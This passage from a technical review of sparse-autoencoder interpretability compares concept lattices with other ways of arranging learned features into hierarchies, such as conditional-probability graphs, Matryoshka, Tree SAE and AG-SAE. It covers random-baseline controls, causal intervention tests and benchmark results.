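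A researcher can also randomize the dictionary and keep the trained network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, the layer Zhang and colleagues used. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder directions close to their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for finding known concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary dictionaries. The version with a fixed encoder is the most useful for lattices, because the crosses depend only on the encoder, and training can change them only by changing the threshold above which each feature counts as active.

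In another test, Korznikov and colleagues created data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but Top-K recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%. The dictionaries recovered mostly the frequent features. In a hierarchy, specific concepts are rarer than the general ones above them, so a lattice built from such a dictionary would be missing much of its lower part.

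These controls rule out different explanations:

| Control | What it keeps | Likely source of an inclusion that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled columns | how often each feature is active | chance |
| Randomized network | the text and the training method | the text or the network's architecture |
| Random encoder | the text and the trained network | the activations, without learned features |
| New seed | everything except the starting weights | something both training runs share |

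An inclusion that reflects what the network has learned should disappear when the columns are shuffled or the network is randomized, and it should still appear with a new seed. If it also appears with a random encoder, it may still come from the network, but training the dictionary did not help find it.

### Firing together and acting together

None of these controls shows that the network uses the order. Two features of the same dictionary can't influence each other, because the encoder computes both from the same activation vector. If their relation matters to the network, changing one or both must have the expected effect on later layers or on the output.

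Chanin and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They switched off the "short" feature and found that it carried the first-letter information, so the general concept was acting through the specific feature even though the table showed no inclusion. A missing inclusion is therefore not evidence that two concepts are unrelated in the network.

The "feature perturbation" in *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is part of training the autoencoder, not another such test, despite its name. It sometimes replaces a parent feature with the sum of its children when rebuilding the activations. This encourages the parent and its children to be interchangeable in the reconstruction, but it doesn't show how changing either would affect the language model. Luo and colleagues mention steering a model at several levels of detail as a possible later use.

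They also found that inputs activating features with the same parent lie close together, and take this as a sign that the hierarchy is present in the model's activations. But their method assigns each feature to the parent with the most similar encoder direction, so features with the same parent tend to have similar directions, and we would expect them to respond to nearby inputs anyway.

Standard benchmarks intervene on language models, but usually on features related to one label and not on parents and children. One measures whether switching off the features for a class affects only that class. Ghosh and colleagues found that this score hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million training tokens, although few of the features matched. Another benchmark measures whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves others alone. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.73 for their random baselines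 and 0.72 for ordinary dictionaries. A successful edit shows that the edited directions affect the network, but very different dictionaries can produce equally successful edits.

Because inclusion is one-sided, one could test it by strengthening each feature in turn. If "poodle" is a kind of "dog", strengthening the "poodle" feature should make the model more likely to continue with facts about dogs in general, but strengthening "dog" should not favour poodles over beagles.

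To test a meet, a researcher could switch off each feature separately and then both together, on tokens where both are active. For the features whose meet contained words such as "ancient" and "fossil", the measured output could be the log-probability of a fitting next word. The interaction is the drop from switching off A, plus the drop from switching off B, minus the drop from switching off both. These made-up numbers show three possible results:

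| How the network uses A and B | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Only in combination | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.6 |

Only the second result would show that the network treats the meet as "A and B". In the first, the two features just add together, and the meet exists only in the table.

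Almost any pair would show some interaction because later layers are nonlinear, so the interaction has to be larger than for other pairs with similar frequencies and a similar number of shared tokens. The researcher should subtract only the two features' contributions from the original activation, since replacing the whole activation with the dictionary's reconstruction would add unrelated errors. A second test could add B on tokens where only A is active and check whether the output moves towards what is typical of the meet. Repeating both tests with a random encoder would show whether the learned features matter.

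### Concepts without a human name

Many of the tests so far treat a mismatch with human categories as a failure. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim disputed this in 2025, arguing, in Zhang and colleagues' summary, that machines have concepts that human vocabulary can't name. Zhang and colleagues also cite Cammarata for the related point that neurons which seem to mix several meanings often detect one coherent pattern. If so, the node for "b" may be a good version of some other concept rather than a poor version of "starts with b".

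Grandien and colleagues found an example that supports this view. In one of their hierarchies for CLIP, a "pool" feature has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below it. The grouping probably reflects something the network learned, even though it looks like a mistake as a visual category, because CLIP was trained to match images with text and the word "pool" is used for both swimming pools and billiards. If so, the grouping should disappear in a network trained on images alone.

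But this view can make almost any result look like a success. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as a set of inputs, so every feature has a concept by definition, even in a randomized network. A mismatch with human labels could mean that the network has an unfamiliar concept or that the feature is an artefact of training.

Researchers can separate these cases without naming the concept. A real concept should recur with new seeds and new text, disappear when the network's weights are random, and have a predictable effect when changed. People who study examples of it should also be able to recognize new ones. Zhang and colleagues provide a partial test of the first kind. They trained dictionaries on photographs without the tench class, and combinations of the remaining features could still partly detect tench. The seven meets that were clear even though their two features seemed unrelated,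 such as the one for adding and deleting, would be good candidates for all these tests.

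## Comparison with other ways of arranging features

Some other methods add links between the features of a dictionary that has already been trained, while others train the dictionary so that its features form a hierarchy. Most of these methods relate only individual features to each other, whereas a concept lattice also includes combinations of features that no single feature represents.

### Graphs of conditional probability

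The closest relative of a concept lattice is a graph that links feature j to feature i if i is usually active wherever j is. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, built such a graph from 8,192 features of CLIP. They divided each image into 196 patches and calculated

C(i, j) = (activation of j summed over patches where i is also active) / (activation of j summed over all patches)

If C(i, j) is at least 0.75, i becomes a parent of j. A feature can have several parents.

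Without the activation weights, C is the probability that i is active given that j is active, which is the share of j's inputs that lie inside i. The graph is then the same as relaxed inclusion between single features. The weights usually change little. In the earlier animal example with a cut at 0.5, the unweighted share of "dog" inside "animal" is 67%. The weighted share is (0.8 + 0.9)/2.7, or 63%, because "poodle", the one "dog" token outside "animal", activates "dog" most strongly.

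At a threshold of 100%, the graph shows the order of the single features within the concept lattice. The lattice also includes their intersections and the implications that need several features in the premise. In the eight-token table, a 75% graph puts b, c and d below a, and c below b. It has no node for the set of tokens with both b and c, which are t2, t3 and t4.

Using image patches rather than whole images as rows prevents some false links, because a field and a cow often appear in the same image but rarely in the same patch. The remaining links mix "kind of" and "part of" relations, since both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" can go below "turtle".

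Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to rate 990 linked pairs, and most ratings were "mostly related" or "fully related". A language model also judged the direction of 1,000 links. It found a clear concept on both sides in 727 cases, a clear parent and child in 376, and the same direction as the graph in 300. The reported accuracy of 80% is 300 out of the 376 links with a clear parent and child. The model confirmed the graph's direction for only 30% of all 1,000 links.

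Inclusion can also link unrelated features. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a feature in GPT-2 that was active on 20% of tokens, had no recognizable meaning and contained many narrower features. Another feature, for time words such as "today" and "morning", contained a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", but was only faintly active on those words.

To filter out such pairs, Cao and colleagues train a linear classifier to detect where the child is active. They then require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the classifier's direction d*:

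score = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

Both false parents scored low, but this score isn't sufficient without inclusion. For a feature active on "Monday", a parent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" scored higher than the one for time words. Researchers could apply the same filter to the links in a concept lattice.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary as a series of nested ones. The first l₁ features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first l₂, and so on:

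loss = Σⱼ ‖x − x̂(first lⱼ features)‖²

This reduces feature absorption. Suppose "starts with s" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one. The general feature then has to be active on the token "short" too, because no other feature in the smallest dictionary supplies the first letter. For Gemma-2-2B, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, measured an absorption score of 51% with an ordinary dictionary and 13% with a Matryoshka one.

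Matryoshka training doesn't specify which feature is the parent of which, so researchers have to add the links afterwards. They could do this with either a graph or a concept lattice. Matryoshka training is therefore compatible with concept lattices, and a lattice might benefit if the training leaves fewer crosses missing from its table.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes a variant in which the nesting applies to the number of active features instead. The autoencoder reconstructs each input from, say, its 64 strongest features, then its 128 strongest, and so on up to the full dictionary.

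### Hierarchy as right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, describe hierarchy by directions instead of sets of inputs. Each concept has a vector, and moving the model's internal state along it makes words for that concept more likely. Making "dog" more likely relative to other animals should not change how likely the next word is to be an animal. The difference between the two vectors must therefore be at right angles to the more general one:

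w_animal · (w_dog − w_animal) = 0

For example, "animal" could be (1, 0) and "dog" (1, 1). The condition also allows a concept to have several parents. If "canine" is (1, 0) and "pet" is (0, 1), then "dog" at (1, 1) satisfies the condition for both parents.

Park and colleagues found this pattern for WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, after a linear transformation of the space. But Golechha and colleagues obtained similar results with random data, so right angles alone are weak evidence of a hierarchy.

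Matching pursuit builds right angles into the autoencoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, select active features one at a time. The encoder picks the direction d that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process with the remainder r:

r_new = r − (d · r)d

The new remainder is at right angles to d. For example, if the vector is (1, 0.3) and the first feature picked is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 0.3). A feature in the direction (0.8, 0.6) then scores 0.18, while one in the direction (0, 1) scores 0.3 and is picked next. Features with similar directions are therefore rarely active together, so a graph or lattice of them would contain few inclusions.

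In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than the other autoencoders, but it had more feature absorption and splitting than an ordinary Top-K dictionary.

### Trees built into the dictionary

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the H-SAE, which attaches a small autoencoder to each feature of a larger one. In one example, a feature for question words has children for "What", "Where" and "Who". The architecture lets a child be active only if its parent is, so the inputs that activate the child are always a subset of those that activate the parent.

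Luo and colleagues train a forest of features from four dictionaries with 2,048 to 16,384 features. Each feature has at most one parent in the next smaller dictionary, and the 20% with the weakest match have none. Besides the perturbation described earlier, training uses the penalty

‖f_parent(x) − Σ f_child(x)‖²

where f is a feature's activation multiplied by its direction. If the penalty were zero, the parent would contribute exactly what its children contribute together. This makes the parent roughly an "or" of its children, like the unions in object-oriented concept lattices. One of the trees starts with science, technology and research, narrows to scientific disciplines, and then separates the word "science" from names such as "biology" and "physics".

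Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE divides a single dictionary into layers and sets a child feature's activation to zero wherever its parent is inactive. The first layer has to reconstruct the activations by itself, then the first two layers together, and so on. During training, the method moves dead features to parents whose inputs are frequent or poorly reconstructed. On GPT-2, a larger share of parent-child pairs met both of Cao and colleagues' conditions with Tree SAE than with Top-K, Matryoshka or matching pursuit. This result is partly expected because they designed the training to satisfy these conditions.

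All three methods allow only one parent, so they have the usual limits of a tree.

### Choosing a whole set of parents

Shen and colleagues remove this limit with AG-SAE, which chooses all of a feature's parents together. A set of parents P for a child c has to meet three conditions:

1. All the parents are active on most of the inputs where c is active.
2. The parents' combined contribution resembles the child's more closely than that of any competing set, including subsets of P.
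3. Adding c to its parents improves the reconstruction, so c is not just a copy.

For the second condition, they use the score

1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²

where z is a feature's activation, d is its direction, and E is the average over inputs where c is active. A feature may also have no parents. The method then trains the dictionary further, using the chosen links to move absorbed information from children back to their parents, and chooses all the parents again.

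One learned relation closely resembles a meet. The child feature is active on references to an appellant, the party who appeals a court decision. Its three parents are active on appeals to higher courts, on "appeal" and related words, and on parties to a lawsuit, respectively. The child is active on at most 38% of any single parent's tokens. The three parents are all active on 448 tokens, and the child is active on 442 of these, or 99%. A concept lattice could express this rule as an implication with three features in its premise, but no pairwise graph could express it.

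The same example shows a weakness of exact lattices. The child is active on 484 tokens, and at least one parent is inactive on 42 of them. An exact lattice would have separate concepts for the child's 484 tokens, the parents' 448 shared tokens and the 442 tokens with all four features, whereas AG-SAE describes them as one relation.

In the final graph for Gemma-2-2B, 65% of the features had no links, 12% were top-level parents, 18% had one parent, and 5% had several. A tree allows only one parent per feature, so it would lose information about almost a quarter of the features with parents.

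Shen and colleagues then checked whether relations held on new text, whether the child added information beyond its parents, and whether a language model found the relation meaningful:

| Method | Absorption | Relations that passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 9% | 70% |
| Feature forest | 10% | 51% |
| Ordinary dictionary, links added later | 51% | 41% |
| Matryoshka, links added as a graph | 13% | 25% |
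| Matryoshka, links added as a tree | 13% | 22% |
| Tree SAE | 5% | 19% |

The first two checks resemble the conditions AG-SAE uses to choose parents, which gives it an advantage. On meaning alone, 77% of AG-SAE's single-parent relations passed, compared with 69% for the ordinary dictionary. Tree SAE came last here despite doing best in Cao and colleagues' own test, so rankings depend heavily on the criteria and perhaps on the model.

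In a more controlled test, Shen and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed. When they selected each link separately, 35% of the relations with several parents held on new text, compared with 66% when they selected whole sets of parents. This is good evidence that combinations of parents contain information that separate links don't. But AG-SAE only finds parents for existing features, so it can't represent a meet that has no feature of its own.

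Another test used data created from 24 known features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE found the correct set of parents for all 24 features, the feature forest for ten and Tree SAE for eight. An ordinary autoencoder recovered all 24 features but gave no information about their parents, so finding features and arranging them are separate problems.

### Clusters and maps

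Clustering methods group features by similarity instead of ordering them. Grouping features with similar decoder directions can miss parent-child pairs. Cao and colleagues examined pairs in which the parent was active on every token where the child was, and found that the two features' decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06 in a Top-K dictionary and 0.04 in a Tree SAE. Some of these pairs were probably unrelated, which would lower the average.

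In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) arrange features by their descriptions. A language model wrote a short explanation for each of 36,864 features from SmolLM2, based on the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly. Marcílio-Jr and Eler turned these explanations into vectors and placed them on a map with several levels of detail. A random walk moves between similar explanations, and the most visited ones become landmarks for the coarser level. A user can select a landmark to see the features around it, such as features for dashes within a larger punctuation group.

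The map is easy to browse and can show rare features, but it depends entirely on the explanations. Features with similar explanations appear close together even if they are never active on the same token. The map also can't show that one feature contains another. Marcílio-Jr and Eler give examples but don't measure how well the map matches the activations.

### Searching for logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a neuron by a formula made of human labels, such as "water and not blue". They start with the labels that best match the inputs where the neuron is active, extend them with "and", "or" and "not", keep the best formulas and repeat. To score a match, they divide the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the formula is true by the number where at least one of these holds.

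The same search can describe the human concept C in the eight-token table, using features in place of labels. The best single feature is c, with a score of 4/5. The best formula with two features is "b or c", with 5/6. A search that keeps only the best formula cannot improve on that. If it also keeps "b and not d", which scores 4/5, the next step finds "(b and not d) or c", which matches C exactly.

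Formula search can find any group of tokens that the features can define, even if it isn't an extent in the lattice. However, it produces a separate formula for each target and doesn't order the formulas. To describe neurons, it also needs labelled inputs. If almost every input has a unique combination of labels, a long enough formula can fit any neuron, which is the same problem rough sets have with unique tokens.

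### Seven measures of a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues set out what a useful hierarchy should satisfy and measured how well six kinds of autoencoder did. In their formulas, p is a parent, c is a child, a is an activation, and e(x) is the network's embedding of image x:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a coherent meaning | s_m = Σ a(x)a(y) sim(e(x), e(y)) / Σ a(x)a(y), over pairs of images, with activations rescaled to between 0 and 1 |
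| Children are more specific | s_ha = 1 if s_m(p) < s_m(c), otherwise 0 |
| Siblings are related | s_ss = the average similarity between the children's typical embeddings |
| An active child implies an active parent | s_ai = P(p active, given c active) |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | s_ad = P(a_p ≥ a_c, given both active) |
| Parents often have an active child | s_rf = P(at least one child active, given p active) |
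| Parent and child strengths rise together | s_cc = rank correlation of a_p with its strongest child's activation, where at least one child is active |

The second measure assumes that the images that activate a specific feature are more alike than those that activate a general one. Grandien and colleagues tested this assumption on ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, where it held for 94% of the links.

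They trained the autoencoders on three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and the image part of Gemma-4 E2B. They used 500,000 images to evaluate the first two and 70,000 for Gemma-4. Except for H-SAE, which has its own links, they built each hierarchy with Wittenmayer and colleagues' method and a stricter threshold of 0.9. They then removed rare features, small isolated groups and parents with too many children. The table shows averages over three seeds for CLIP:

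| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Links | Maximum depth | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.67 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE, separate feature groups | 974 | 2,641 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.67 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |

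Most hierarchies had about two levels, with few features below them; the exception was Matryoshka with nested sparsity. Its features below the top level had about two parents each, so a tree, which allows only one parent per feature, would have had to drop around half of the links.

Some of this extra depth may come from near-duplicates. About 1,700 features in that hierarchy were each active together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images where either was active. Grandien and colleagues also found the clearest difference in specificity between the first two levels.

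The ordinary Top-K dictionary already grouped related features and mostly put specific ones below general ones. But parent features were often active when none of their children were, and the strengths of parents and children matched poorly. Nested dictionaries produced mostly abstract features with no clear difference in specificity. The pattern was similar for all three encoders, which suggests that how the autoencoder is trained matters more than which network it describes.

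H-SAE kept parents and children active together, as designed, but its hierarchy had little meaning. The features' coherence was close to random, and parents were almost always more specific than their children. For example, one parent responded to scenes of nature and pollution, while its children had no clear connection to either. The test used images and one set of hyperparameters, so H-SAE may work better on text.

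Every method that produced a hierarchy had a problem with soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Suppose that on three images the parent's activations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the child's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The parent is active whenever the child is, but their rank correlation is −1. A yes-or-no table would show perfect inclusion and hide the problem, but the graded inclusion of fuzzy formal concept analysis would detect it. With the Łukasiewicz implication, the child is contained in the parent only to degree 0.5, because of the third image.

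The method also removes a direct link whenever a longer path connects two features. Since relaxed inclusion isn't transitive, a reader can't tell from the path whether the direct link existed.

### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Several parents | Combinations without their own feature | Uses activation strength | Main cost | Human labels | Evidence about the relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
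| Conditional-probability graph | yes | no | as weights | one pass over the data | no | people rated most links as related |
| Matryoshka | if links are added later | no | in training | new dictionary | no | 22–25% passed Shen and colleagues' checks |
| Matching pursuit | if links are added later | no | in training | new dictionary | no | almost no inclusions on images |
| H-SAE | no | no | in training | new dictionary | no | close to random on images |
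| Feature forest | no | no | in training | several dictionaries | no | 51% passed |
| Tree SAE | no | no | in training | new dictionary | no | best in its own test, 19% passed Shen and colleagues' checks |
| AG-SAE | yes | no | yes | repeated training | no | 70% passed |
| Map of explanations | no order | no | only to choose examples | one explanation per feature | no | examples only |
| Formula search | no order | yes, also "or" and "not" | no | one search per neuron | yes | match with labelled inputs |
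| Right angles | yes | yes, as sums | yes | one direction per concept | yes | random data look similar |
| Concept lattice | yes | yes | only with intervals or grades | can grow exponentially | no | clear rules for 37 of 120 selected meets |

None of this evidence shows that a network uses the relations between features. Shen and colleagues found that switching off AG-SAE's best feature for a given first letter had a 21% larger effect than switching off the best one in an ordinary dictionary. This suggests that the training improved the features, but it doesn't test the relations between them.

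A conditional-probability graph is the most practical choice for a quick overview of an existing dictionary, because it takes little compute and lets a feature have several parents. A concept lattice is worth the extra compute only if combinations of features matter, as they did for the appellant feature. Most methods that train a new dictionary could also supply the table for a lattice, so researchers can use both.

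### How to test a lattice against the alternatives

Neither Grandien and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues included a concept lattice in their comparisons. A fair test would use the same features and the same text for every method. Otherwise, a method could do better because of its feature dictionary rather than how it arranges the features.

A researcher could compare four methods on one ordinary dictionary for Gemma-2-2B: a conditional-probability graph, a tree that keeps only each feature's best parent, AG-SAE's choice of parent sets without further training, and an iceberg lattice filtered by delta-stability. The researcher could divide the text into three parts, for building the structures, setting thresholds and testing. Each method could contribute the same number of rules, such as 10,000. A rule from the graph would have one feature in its premise, while a rule from the lattice could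 have several.

The first task would be to hide one feature's activation on each test token and predict it from the other features. For the appellant feature, the rule with all three parents would do far better than any rule with only one, and the task would measure how common such cases are. Repeating it with shuffled columns would show how many rules succeed by chance, and a classifier trained on all the other features would show how well any method could predict the hidden activation.

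The second task would test combinations that have no feature of their own. A language model could write a rule for each meet and use it to find matching tokens in new text, without knowing which method had produced the group. The comparison would be random pairs of features, matched for frequency and size of overlap. Another test could add combinations that the dictionary has no feature for to Shen and colleagues' artificial data and count how many the lattice recovers.

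If the lattice's rules predicted no better than the graph's, and its meets were no clearer than the random ones, the simpler graph would be enough. If the lattice did better only on the clarity of its meets, it would be more useful for finding new concepts than for summarizing how known features fire together.
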